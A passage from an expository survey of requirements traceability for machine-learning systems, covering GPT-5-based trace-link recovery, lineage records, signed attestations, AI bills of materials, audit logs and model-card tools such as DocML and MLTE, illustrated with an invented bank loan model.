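Language models since 2025 can take in much more text at once, so Banerjee and colleagues skipped the search step. They gave GPT-5 one requirement at a time, together with every file in the program, and asked which files implement that requirement. In a cautious prompt, they asked only for links and reasons. In a broad prompt, they also told the model to maximize recall and to prefer false links to missed ones.

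The researchers also tested two methods in which several agents, each a separate use of GPT-5, check one another's work. In self-correction, one agent proposes links, a critic flags those that look false, and an author decides on the final list. In a debate, one agent lists the files that implement the requirement while another lists those that don't. They exchange lists, each argues for changes to the other's, and a judge decides.

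| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | Broad | 30.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| One agent reads everything | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| One agent reads everything | Broad | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Self-correction | Broad | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| Debate | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
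| Debate | Broad | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

Each figure is an average over the three benchmarks, so the F2 scores in the table may not match those calculated from the other two columns. For one agent with the broad prompt, the formula would give 47.3% instead of the reported 46.3%.

Banerjee and colleagues emphasize that recall rose by 38.6 points, from 42.3% to 80.9%, but most of this gain came from the prompt. When both methods used the cautious prompt, reading the whole program raised recall by only 8 points, at almost the same precision. Switching the agent to the broad prompt added about 30 more points and lowered precision by 26 points. With the broad prompt, LiSSA had a slightly higher F2 than the single agent. However, LiSSA's search step keeps its recall below 60%, so an auditor who wants to find most of the links still needs a method that reads the whole program.

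On UC53, the single agent with the cautious prompt found four of the six correct files and proposed four wrong ones. It missed `SiteTableModel`, which contains no reference to feedback, visits or comments, and `ControlData`, in which only 30 of 281 lines deal with checking visits.

The debating agents did better than the single agent when the evidence was indirect. In one iTrust use case, a health worker views a laboratory procedure with the names of the patient and the technician. The stored record contains only ID numbers, so the program looks up the names using files that never mention laboratory procedures. With the cautious prompt, the single agent found one of the six files involved. The debating agents found three, including a user-login file that also contains a function for looking up names.

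All of these results come from GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so newer models may well do better. But the benchmarks have been public for years, and GPT-5's training data may include some of them, so an auditor's results on a private program could be worse. Further tests are planned on larger industrial programs, including some too long for the model to process at once.

### How the wording of requirements affects recovery

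Results vary widely between requirements, which the averages don't show. Under Dronology's requirement RE77, each waypoint must have a longitude, latitude and altitude. According to the answer key, 76 of the program's 184 files help implement it. The single agent found 2 of them with the cautious prompt and 28 with the broad one. Requirement 12 at the bank may be just as difficult, because it limits the behaviour of the whole system and doesn't name any component.

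Hey and Frattini studied such differences systematically. They looked for 28 types of supposed defect in 189 use cases from eTour and iTrust, labelling 13 types by hand and the rest with software. Twelve types varied too little to analyse. For the other 16, they used a statistical model to estimate how each affected the accuracy of five recovery methods, from word weights to LiSSA.

Recovery was less accurate when the description of one function was spread across several use cases. Long steps, negatives, words like "it" that refer to something earlier, and sentences that didn't start with a noun phrase also tended to reduce accuracy. Some textbook defects improved it. For example, implementation details in a requirement, which engineers usually advise against, give a recovery method words to match with the code.

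The researchers report that 13 of the 16 defect types had at least a weak effect on some measure of accuracy. They counted an effect as at least weak if its 50% credible interval excluded zero, a test that a defect with no effect would pass about half the time. The finding about scattered descriptions is much firmer. Precision was also up to 20 points higher for use cases with many true links, but this is partly arithmetic, because a search that always returns 20 files will return more correct ones when there are more to find.

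Still, with little effort, the bank could make a later audit easier by mentioning the weighting of errors by age in requirement 12. Even a search using word weights might then find `weight_errors`. But the requirement would also commit the bank to one way of meeting the limit, and programmers might find a better one.

### Checking proposed links

At 17.8% precision, an auditor has to check between five and six proposed links for each true one, and at 80.9% recall, about a fifth of the true links are still missing. Across the three benchmarks, the single agent with the broad prompt proposed 4,759 links. At one minute each, checking them would take 79 hours, compared with 780 hours for all 46,822 possible pairs. The debating agents with the same prompt proposed 3,062 links, which would take 51 hours, but they found 106 fewer true links. The extra checking seems worthwhile for an audit of one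 public claim, which concerns only a few requirements.

The missing fifth limits what an auditor can conclude. The auditor can easily confirm a proposed link by opening the file, but if the software proposes no link for requirement 12, the bank may still have implemented it. A recovered link also doesn't show why somebody wrote the code, so the auditor would still have to ask about the line that multiplies some errors by 1.5.

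People also make mistakes when checking links. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (2018) describes earlier studies in which analysts corrected lists of proposed links. They tended to improve inaccurate lists a lot but make accurate ones worse, by removing true links and adding false ones. *Automating Requirements Traceability* reports similar findings, but still stresses that safety-critical projects need people to validate the links.

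When precision is low, even careful checking can leave many false links. Suppose an auditor who judges 90% of links correctly checks the single agent's 4,759 proposals, of which 788 are true and 3,971 false. The auditor would accept about 709 true links and 397 false ones. More than a third of the accepted links would be false, and recall would fall from 80% to 72%. A second person checking the accepted links would remove most of the false ones but also some more of the true ones.

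Explanations from a language model might help, but they could also make false links more convincing. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 to link goals of the Rust programming-language project to developers' chat messages. In a pilot, they found that plausible links often needed checking against the surrounding discussion and Rust's documentation.

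Dąbrowski and colleagues could not report recall, because nobody had a complete list of the true links among 80,642 messages. An auditor will have the same problem. One solution is to pick a few requirements at random, trace them by hand and see how many of those links the software found. If it found 16 out of 20, recall is probably between 58% and 92%. That range is wide, but it is measured on the program under audit rather than on a tourism benchmark.

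### Machine-learning code

The benchmarks contain ordinary software, with files for forms, databases and flight plans. *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures* (Lacroix, Precioso and colleagues, 2026) studies machine-learning code, though not its links to requirements. It tests whether language models small enough to run cheaply can tell which stage of the work a piece of code belongs to, such as preparing data, training a model or evaluating it. The code came from notebooks, files in which data scientists write and run code in short blocks.

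The researchers compared the best small language model with two existing methods. One looks up each function in a hand-made list of about 400. The list covered only 31% of the instructions in its own test notebooks, since programmers keep using new functions. The other method, a classifier trained on hand-labelled notebooks, had an F1 of 0.71. The small model did well without training on labelled notebooks, but no better than the existing methods. Its answers also changed significantly when the researchers replaced the stage names with synonyms.

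This kind of labelling could help an auditor find the bank's evaluation script among hundreds of notebook blocks, and a person could then link it to requirement 12. Finding the code directly from the requirement may be harder than in the benchmarks, because much machine-learning code consists of calls to general-purpose libraries, with names like `fit` and `predict` that would be the same for a loan model or a spam filter. LiSSA's search missed more than half of the true links even on Dronology, where most names are descriptive. These methods also compare text with text, so they could propose a link to the bank's training script but not to anything in the trained weights.

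## Letting the training pipeline record what was used

A training pipeline is the series of programs that prepares the data, trains a model and tests it. Because the pipeline opens the files and applies the settings, it can also produce a lineage record, which lists the files and settings it used.

Engineers who favour lineage records argue that they avoid the weaknesses of both earlier approaches. A logging step runs every time the pipeline does, so it doesn't rely on programmers, who often put off recording links. It records the files the pipeline opened, which avoids the many errors recovery software makes when it infers links from wording. A lineage record can also cover the trained weights. If the bank trained five loan models, an auditor could use the record to find which of them produced the 2.1-point gap on the model card.

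### How a pipeline makes the record

Someone can change a dataset's contents and keep its file name, so pipelines also compute a content hash, a short code that depends on every character in the file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If two files have the same hash, an auditor can safely treat them as identical.

Most teams keep their code in Git, a version-control system that stores each saved version, or commit, under a hash, an ID computed from its contents. Datasets are usually too large for Git, so tools like DVC store the data elsewhere and put only its hash in Git, next to the code. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes a system called LIFEDATA that uses Git and DVC to keep versions of datasets, their labels and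 information about who labelled them.

An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, saves the settings, results and output files of each run. Programmers specify what to save by adding a few lines to the training script. A common mistake is to edit the script and run it without committing the change, so the tracker may store the ID of the old commit. The bank can prevent this by configuring the pipeline to run only code that has been committed to Git.

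*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a common vocabulary for such records. It has three basic types: entities (things such as files), activities (such as a training run) and agents (those who bear some responsibility for what happened). An activity uses some entities, generates others and is associated with an agent, who may be acting on behalf of another.

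Here is an invented record of one training run of the loan model, along with the evaluation that followed. The hashes are shortened.

| | Training run 212 | Evaluation run 213 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 May 2026, 09:14 to 09:52 | 4 May 2026, 09:53 to 09:55 |
| Used: data | Loans version 7, training part (`9c41e0`) | Loans version 7, test part (`27d8b3`) |
| Used: code | `train.py`, commit `5e07b2` | `evaluate.py`, commit `5e07b2` |
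| Used: settings | Errors on over-60s count 1.5 times; 40 passes through the data; random seed 11 | Refuse applicants with a risk above 20% |
| Used: model | | Model 31 (`a83f16`) |
| Generated | Model 31 (`a83f16`) | Wrong refusals: 112 of 1,000 borrowers over 60, 819 of 9,000 others |
| Associated with | Pipeline account, acting for the credit-risk team | Pipeline account, acting for the credit-risk team |

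The model's hash links the two runs, so the auditor knows that the bank tested the model that run 212 produced. It doesn't show whether the bank still uses that model. The auditor can also run `evaluate.py` again on the same model and data, and should get the same counts. Repeating the training is less reliable because different hardware can change the weights slightly, even with the same random seed.

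The record needs to include the 20% cut-off because a different cut-off would change both refusal rates without changing the model's hash.

PROV also has a relation for derivation, which means that one entity influenced another. A pipeline can't establish this just by logging what it opened. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, run 212 might have opened a file with a postcode column and dropped that column before training. The record would show that the run used the file, but not that postcodes affected the model.

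### What projects log in practice

A pipeline records only what someone has set it up to record. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that dealt to some extent with privacy, fairness, explanation or security. They found 2,937 relevant log statements (lines of code that write to a log) and classified a sample of 340 by hand.

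| What the statement logs | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging and general messages | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 3.2% |

None of the categories covers fairness, and the researchers conclude that projects don't log fairness metrics. It would be safer to conclude that they rarely do, because finding no fairness statements in a sample of 340 is compatible with about 25 among all 2,937. Only 14 of the projects called a fairness library, so many of the others may have had no fairness results to log. The high share of debugging messages is also unsurprising, because 250 of the 340 statements used Python's general-purpose logging tools and only 33 used MLflow or Weights & Biases.

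Still, the finding is a problem for an auditor with a question about requirement 12, because a typical project might have a good record of its training settings but none of its error rates by age. When Foalem and colleagues asked practitioners whether their logging supported responsible AI, one replied that it did not "because the top-down commitment is missing". The technical obstacle is small, at least at the bank, where the evaluation script already computes the two rates and needs only another line or two to save them.

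In *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (2026), Zampetti and colleagues studied 969 Python projects that used at least one of eight frameworks for running machine-learning systems. Nirujan and colleagues report that the study found lightweight experiment trackers were much more widely used than tools that manage the whole workflow or check a model after deployment. Developers seem more willing to adopt a tool that helps them immediately, as a tracker does by showing which settings worked best last week.

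### Signed statements about each step

An ordinary tracker doesn't stop the bank's staff from editing its records. A digital signature makes this harder. The signer computes it from a file and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes the file afterwards, the check fails.

The software project in-toto applies signatures to a whole chain of steps. According to its README, the project owner first writes a layout, which lists the steps and who may perform each one. When someone performs a step, in-toto records the command and the files involved. At the bank, the layout might require data preparation, then training, then evaluation. If the evaluated model had a different hash from the one training produced, a check could expose the substitution.

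Later formats allow signed statements about almost anything. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement has a subject, identified by name and hash, and a predicate containing information about the subject. For the loan model, the subject would be model 31 with hash `a83f16`, and the predicate could contain the rest of the column for run 212. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes an outer envelope that holds the signature.

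SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines on how far people can trust such statements. It was designed for software packages, but a training run also turns input files into an output file. SLSA's *Build* page sets out three levels. At level 1, the build system automatically generates a description of how it made the package, which helps to catch mistakes but is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the description. At level 3, the platform must also keep its signing key away from the steps that users define, and prevent one run from influencing another. An analyst who writes the bank's training script could then not use it to steal the key and sign a false record.

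Even level 3 doesn't measure the quality of the code, and SLSA doesn't address organizations that produce malicious software on purpose. This is a serious limitation for an outside auditor, who may doubt the producer, because SLSA mainly protects a trustworthy producer and its customers from tampering.

Model signing applies to the finished model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model and covers the list with one signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how a training workflow can sign models automatically. The workflow obtains a certificate that is tied to its identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature goes into a transparency log, where the company can notice models that an insider has signed without permission.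 OpenSSF, the foundation behind the format, reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model hubs have integrated it.

A valid signature proves who published the model and that nobody has changed it since, but not which data went into it. Details of training data were still a planned addition when the format came out. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine signed lineage with trusted hardware to cover the whole pipeline, and they try this approach on two example pipelines. Trusted hardware here means processors that protect a computation and can provide evidence of what code they ran.

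### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials puts these records into a list that other organizations' software can read. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX to AI. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has an AI profile for a model's origin, type, training, test metrics and limitations, and a Dataset profile for the data's origin, preparation and known biases.

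The group considered 103 possible fields and kept only those it could agree on. To encourage developers to adopt the format, it made only 5 of the 20 fields in the AI profile and 6 of the 18 in the Dataset profile compulsory. A bill of materials can therefore follow the format and still omit much of what an auditor wants to know.

The quality of a bill depends on its source. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a generator that builds a CycloneDX bill from a model's public page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such a bill repeats what the developer wrote, so it can't be used to check the model card. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that instead extracts information from the pipeline's records, though it uses a language model to help write the bill. The tool's developers have yet to test it in industry.

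The formats also have gaps. According to *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), CycloneDX 1.6 had no clear place as of October 2025 to record changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Quantization could move a few borderline applicants across the bank's cut-off. Sharif adds, in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that neither format provides cryptographic verification of what it lists. A separate signature can show who issued a bill of materials, but not that its contents are true.

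A bill of materials is most useful when someone finds a fault in a shared component. If a data supplier admits that its birth dates were wrong for 2024, the bank can search its bills of materials for every model that used those dates.

### Adding approvals to the record

The records described so far cover what machines did, but the auditor may also want to know who decided to release the loan model and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes recording such decisions in the same log as technical events. The design has three types of decision: approvals, waivers of a normal control, and attestations, in which someone vouches for a fact such as the licence of a dataset. Each entry names the person responsible, gives their reasons and identifies the model, dataset or deployment it applies to.

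The design works just as well for a loan model. After run 213, the head of credit risk might approve model 31 for six months, on condition that the team tests it on more borrowers over 60. The bank could also log why it set the limit at 3 points. Gotel and Finkelstein found that people rarely recorded this sort of early decision well. Organizations can add rules to the log, such as requiring approval before deployment.

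The log links its entries by hash:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

where $e_i$ is entry $i$ and $h_{i-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous entry. If someone changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches, and if they correct that hash, entry 6 no longer matches. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning.

However, the chain alone doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the whole file. They can change entry 5 and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the last few entries. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the latest hash, kept somewhere the bank can't alter it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and outside timestamping services for stronger protection, but their working version uses only the chain.

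That version is a small Python library that attaches to a common training tool with a line or two of code. People enter approvals through a command-line program. The researchers worked through two imagined incidents, one involving a bank's mortgage chatbot and the other a tool that drafts doctors' notes, to show which entries an investigator would use. They describe the effort as modest but did not measure running time or storage, and the paper reports no trial of the system by any organization. They point out that the log records the order of events, not their causes. If complaints rise a week after the bank deploys a new model, someone still has to find out whether the model was responsible.

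### Following individual training samples

The record for run 212 identifies a dataset but doesn't show what happened to each loan in it. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, January 2026) presents a second design, FG-Trac, which keeps a history of every sample. It logs a coded ID for each person, whether their data was used for training or testing, and when the pipeline used it. For models that combine several types of data, such as scans and text, it can also log how much attention the model gave to each type.

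FG-Trac also estimates how training on sample $j$ affected the model's error on sample $i$:

$$I(j \to i) = \sum_{c} \nabla \ell(\theta_c, i) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_c, j)$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the set of weights the pipeline saved at checkpoint $c$ during training, and $\ell$ is the model's error on a sample. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises that error fastest, so training on $j$ moves the weights against $j$'s gradient. With two weights and gradients of (3, 1) for $i$ and (2, −1) for $j$, the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5. This positive score means that a small training step on $j$ would also reduce the error on $i$, while a negative score would mean that the step increases that error.

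To protect the logs, FG-Trac hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes them again until only one, called the root, is left. Changing any entry would change the root. FG-Trac publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that the developer can't secretly rewrite. With eight entries, an auditor can check one against the root using three other hashes, without seeing the other seven entries.

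The researchers first tested FG-Trac on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures, and then on two sets of brain scans.

| | Pictures | Autism scans | ADHD scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 60,000 | 871 | 582 |
| Accuracy without FG-Trac | 76.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy with FG-Trac | 76.2% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Seconds per pass through the data, without | 9.31 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Seconds per pass through the data, with | 9.47 | 1.31 | 0.83 |
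| Size of the logs | 1.2 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.5 GB |

Accuracy barely changed. Training took less than 2% longer on the pictures but 2.5 to 2.9 times as long on the scans, so the added time seems to depend heavily on the type of model. The number of samples is also a poor guide to storage, since 871 people's scans needed almost as much space as 60,000 pictures. The influence scores looked sensible in the paper's one example for the pictures, where a picture of a deer helped the model with other deer and slightly hindered it with frogs, cats and horses.

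At the bank, the log of training and test roles might be more useful than the influence scores. An auditor could use it to check that none of the 10,000 test borrowers also appeared in the training data, since any overlap would make the measured gap unreliable. The auditor could also check whether run 212 used any applications that the bank should have deleted under requirement 17.

FG-Trac has a privacy weakness because its coded IDs are plain SHA-256 hashes. If the original IDs were customer numbers, anyone with a list of possible numbers could hash them and look for matches. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator can bypass the logging. The published root shows that nobody changed the entries afterwards, but not that they were complete or true to begin with.

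### Which requirement did the run serve?

Critics object that a lineage record shows what ran but not which requirement it served. For example, the record for run 212 doesn't include the reason errors on older borrowers count 1.5 times as much. Koch (2026) similarly objects in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that an organization might mistake signed statements and bills of materials for proof that a system meets its requirements.

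Koch proposes a rule for deciding what each piece of evidence can prove. Every source of evidence has a fixed list of properties that it can establish, and the rule ignores or rejects anything beyond that list:

$$\text{Trusted}(e) = \text{Claimed}(e) \cap \text{Allowed}(\text{source of } e)$$

A claim passes only if the trusted properties of its evidence together cover everything the claim needs, and no evidence for the claim shows a failure. Suppose the bank decides that the claim "model 31 meets requirement 12" needs a measured gap within the limit and approval from the head of credit risk. The evaluation script can establish the first, and a signed approval can establish the second. A bill of materials cannot establish either, even if it has a field marked "compliant".

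Supporters of lineage records reply that the bank can label a run or a test with requirement 12's number. Most trackers let users add labels to a run, and PROV lets them record the plan an agent was following, which could be the test procedure for requirement 12. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system by Nweke and Yeng that links each legal obligation to a technical control, an automatic check and the resulting evidence, and can block a model's release if the evidence is missing. Such links still seem uncommon in work on lineage. The review's chart places only one study of traceability and provenance at the requirements stage, compared with 14 of audit and compliance.

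Labelling a run with the requirement it serves works better for tests than for training runs. Run 212 served requirement 12, but it also served the bank's general aim of predicting defaults, so a label on the whole run wouldn't explain the factor of 1.5. Run 213 measured the quantity that requirement 12 limits, so the auditor could use its label to find the result to check. Somebody still has to choose the label, and the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the evaluation script was faulty.

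A label stays the same when the text of its requirement changes, as do the constants in Schlathölter's ReqToCode. Koch proposes using hashes to tie each decision to the exact model and a frozen version of the requirements. So far, tests of this design show only that the code follows its own rules in prepared scenarios, but the idea is simple enough for the bank to adopt with an ordinary tracker. If the bank tightened the limit to 2 points, the hash of requirement 12 would change, and the pipeline could flag the result of run 213 for review. Correcting a spelling mistake would also change the hash, so a person would have to look at each case. The tighter limit would matter here because model 31's gap of 2.1 points would exceed it.

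## Tying the model card to code and tests

The bank keeps the record of run 213 internal. Applicants, journalists and other lenders see only the model card, which has one sentence about requirement 12: "Wrong refusals are 2.1 percentage points more common among applicants over 60." Some researchers who study model documentation therefore want tracing to start from the card, with each statement linked to the code or test that supports it.

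The main argument for this view is that outsiders act on what they read in the card. If the bank keeps perfect lineage records but somebody types 1.2 instead of 2.1 into the card, readers get a false figure and nothing in the pipeline fails. With a link from the sentence to run 213, an auditor could find the mistake in a minute. Starting from the card also limits the work, since a program may have thousands of functions but a card might have 50 statements. It also exposes unsupported claims. If the bank had written "The model treats all age groups fairly", the person adding the link would find no test of so broad a claim and would have to reword or delete the sentence.

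### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, when developers mostly compared models by their scores on a whole test dataset. They wanted developers to also report results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the nine proposed sections. The last column of this table is invented.

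| Section | Contents | What the bank could link it to |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version, date, type of model, licence, contact | The hash of model 31 |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses to avoid | The requirements |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Requirement 12 and `fill_birth_date` |
| Metrics | How the developer measures performance | `evaluate.py` |
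| Evaluation data | The test data, why the developer chose it and how it was prepared | Loans version 7, test part |
| Training data | The data the model learned from | Loans version 7, training part |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Run 213 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseen risks and steps to reduce them | `weight_errors` and the approval of model 31 |
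| Caveats and recommendations | Any other concerns | A note that the test data cover only past borrowers |

The sections on metrics, data and results describe things that exist as files or runs, so the bank can link each section precisely to them. The sections on intended use and ethics mostly describe decisions, so links to code are less useful. The best link for these may be to a requirement or to the kind of signed approval that Ojewale and colleagues propose.

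### What developers put in their cards

Bhat and colleagues studied how closely developers followed the proposal. They collected 132 documents: 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub, 28 from companies and, for comparison, 30 GitHub pages that didn't mention model cards. They first tried to judge how well each document covered a topic, but the raters disagreed too often, so they instead answered 22 yes-or-no questions about whether each document included particular information.

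Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% of the documents mentioned uses to avoid, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% described steps to reduce an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support their statements about ethics. The most downloaded models on Hugging Face had cards no more complete than those of less popular models. In 45 documents, the developers linked to an academic paper without summarizing it.

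Many statements were also too vague to link to anything. In one company's card, the only statement about ethics was that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. An auditor could confirm that the data were missing, but not that the model was unbiased. (At the bank, nobody could compute the gap in requirement 12 without applicants' ages.) Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images is much better. It warns that the model may miss objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden, which anyone with suitable pictures can test.

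Hugging Face had about 19,000 models when Bhat and colleagues did their study. By 2026 it had 2.9 million, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Many of the newer models have little documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models have a card and that the median card is 238 words long.

In *AI Model Cards* (2025), Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 cards for popular or trending models on four sites. Of these, 39 covered the training data and 36 gave evaluation results. Risks appeared in 34 cards and bias in 22, but only 4 cards (4%) gave steps to reduce risks and only 5 (6%) gave steps to reduce bias. These shares are no better than what Bhat and colleagues found, although the samples differ.

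Other counts are hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face model cards, while Mehraj and colleagues found them in 40% of the cards they studied. Mehraj and colleagues included sites whose cards contain very little information, and they may have applied a stricter standard.

*A Large-Scale Measurement*, the largest count, used software to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. It found limitations for 17% of models, a safety-risk assessment for 10%, and intended uses for none. The last figure can't be right, because Mehraj and colleagues found intended uses in 69 of their 90 cards. The software probably failed to extract them. The report that 59% of models link to a code repository is also doubtful. For four of the five types of model that the researchers break down in detail, every model had such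 a link, so the software may sometimes have filled it in by itself. Even a real link to a repository doesn't identify which file supports a given sentence in the model card.

### DocML

Bhat and colleagues concluded that most developers treat documentation as an afterthought, so they built DocML, an extension that brings it into JupyterLab, where many data scientists already write and run notebooks. DocML lists the sections of a model card in a panel beside the notebook. When a user edits a section, DocML stores the text in a notebook cell and displays it in the panel, so the notebook and the card share one copy. It also shows a short description of what belongs in a section when users point at the title, and warns them if they export a card with empty sections.

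DocML makes trace links in four steps:

1. It looks up the library calls in each code cell to work out which stage of the work the cell belongs to, such as data cleaning, training or evaluation.
2. The user corrects any stage that it got wrong or missed.
3. It stores the stage in the cell's metadata, which the notebook file keeps out of sight, and adds a comment to the code so that people can see the link.
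4. A reader who is looking at a section of the card can click on the matching stage and jump to its cells.

These links are coarse. A reader checking the bank's figure of 2.1 points would be led to all the evaluation cells, not just the one that counts wrong refusals. The automatic step also covers only four common libraries unless someone adds more, so it will probably miss many calls, as the hand-made list did in Lacroix and colleagues' comparison.

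To test DocML, Bhat and colleagues recruited 16 people with notebook experience and randomly gave half of them the tool. Everyone received a notebook with an incomplete model card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. They first chose between two models and completed the card for their choice, then built a new model and updated the card. The researchers had planted three errors in the card without telling the participants. The errors concerned a library, a training setting and a description of the data.

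| | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 8 |
| Wrote about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors repaired | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

Seven of the eight people in the DocML group used the links to find code. The eighth couldn't because a technical fault made DocML unavailable to them until the end of the second task. In the other group, at least six people struggled to find the right cells, and one scrolled through the whole notebook several times.

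The fault also affects the other two results. The person without a working tool was one of the three who wrote about ethics, and the only one in that group to repair two errors. Without that person, two of the seven DocML users wrote about ethics, and the seven repaired 7 of 21 errors (33%, against 42% in the other group). If the tool made no difference and two of the 15 people were going to write about ethics anyway, both would be DocML users about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that DocML encourages people to write about ethics. Any effect probably came from the descriptions and examples in the panel, since an ethics section has little code to jump to.

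The result for errors is harder for supporters of this view to explain, because links from a card to its code should make disagreements between the two easier to notice. Mäder and Egyed's participants did much better with links, but they started from a bug report or a requested change, so they knew what they were looking for. The people testing DocML had no reason to suspect those particular statements. A link took them to the right cell, but they still had to compare the setting in the card with the one in the code. An auditor who checks every statement might benefit more, but the experiment didn't test that.

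DocML did prevent a different kind of error, because it leaves only one copy of the documentation to correct. Six of the eight people without it corrected the card but left the notebook's explanations unchanged, so the two no longer matched.

### MLTE

A team can write its tests first and generate the document from the results, instead of linking finished text to code. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) describes a process and a Python library for doing this, called MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt"). The US Army's AI Integration Center developed MLTE with Carnegie Mellon University.

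Here is how the bank might take fairness through the 2023 version.

The developers first meet the people who will use the model and agree on a goal for accuracy. They train and test models until one reaches that goal. Then both groups meet again to negotiate other qualities, such as robustness, cost and fairness. This is when the bank's lending staff and lawyers would settle on the limit of 3 points and the age of 60.

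The developers list the agreed qualities, which MLTE calls properties, in a specification that the library saves. The 2023 version sorted its ready-made properties into functionality, robustness and costs, so the bank would probably have to write its own property for equal treatment by age, which the library allows.

Next, the developers choose a measurement for each property. A measurement is a function that computes something about the model, and the library saves its result. The bank could wrap `evaluate.py` as a measurement and save the result of 2.1 points. The developers also write a validator, a function that compares the result with the acceptable range. The bank's validator would check that the gap is no more than 3 points, and model 31 would pass.

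Finally, the library combines the specification with the checked results in a report. The report's fairness statement comes from the test, so nobody can mistype it. If a retrained model has a gap of 3.4 points, the validator will fail when the team reruns the tests.

The result still depends on how people write the functions. An error in `evaluate.py` would carry over into the report. The validator above also ignores the confidence interval around the gap, even though the interval extends past the 3-point limit. The bank could write a stricter validator that passes only if the whole interval is within the limit, and model 31 would then fail. With MLTE, someone would at least have to make this choice in code that an auditor can read.

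The report also doesn't link fairness to the part of the training script that is supposed to produce it. MLTE's report isn't a public model card, so somebody at the bank has to copy the figure into the card. A link from the card back to the report would make the copied figure easy to check.

MLTE's process has changed since 2023. According to its current documentation, developers and other stakeholders negotiate throughout development, using quality-attribute scenarios that describe a situation and how the system should respond. Teams record their agreements in a negotiation card. In MLTE's template for the card, each goal has one or more metrics, and each metric has a baseline to reach. For example, a system might have to identify voice recordings of a particular person with accuracy above 90%.

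Under the template, a team that can't measure a goal directly chooses a proxy and justifies it. This would be very useful at the bank, which would have to explain in the negotiation card why results for past borrowers should hold for all applicants.

Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated MLTE when they published their paper. In slides from the following year, Carnegie Mellon University's *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024), MLTE's developers report that the Army center uses it in developing models, with "very positive feedback and results". However, this praise comes from the people who built the tool. A comparison with teams that use ordinary tests and write their own reports would be much more informative.

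### Cards and requirements

Neither tool specifies what a card should contain. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) tried to work this out from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. They listed 43 ethical requirements for documentation, such as explaining how developers looked for bias in the model's output. The table shows how many of these requirements each source covers.

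| Source | Requirements covered, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI | 34 |
| Original model card proposal | 20 |
| Five cards that earlier studies had praised | 13 |
| Five cards for trending models | 11 |

A developer who followed the 2019 proposal fully would therefore cover fewer than half of the requirements. Some information is missing from model cards because the template does not include it.

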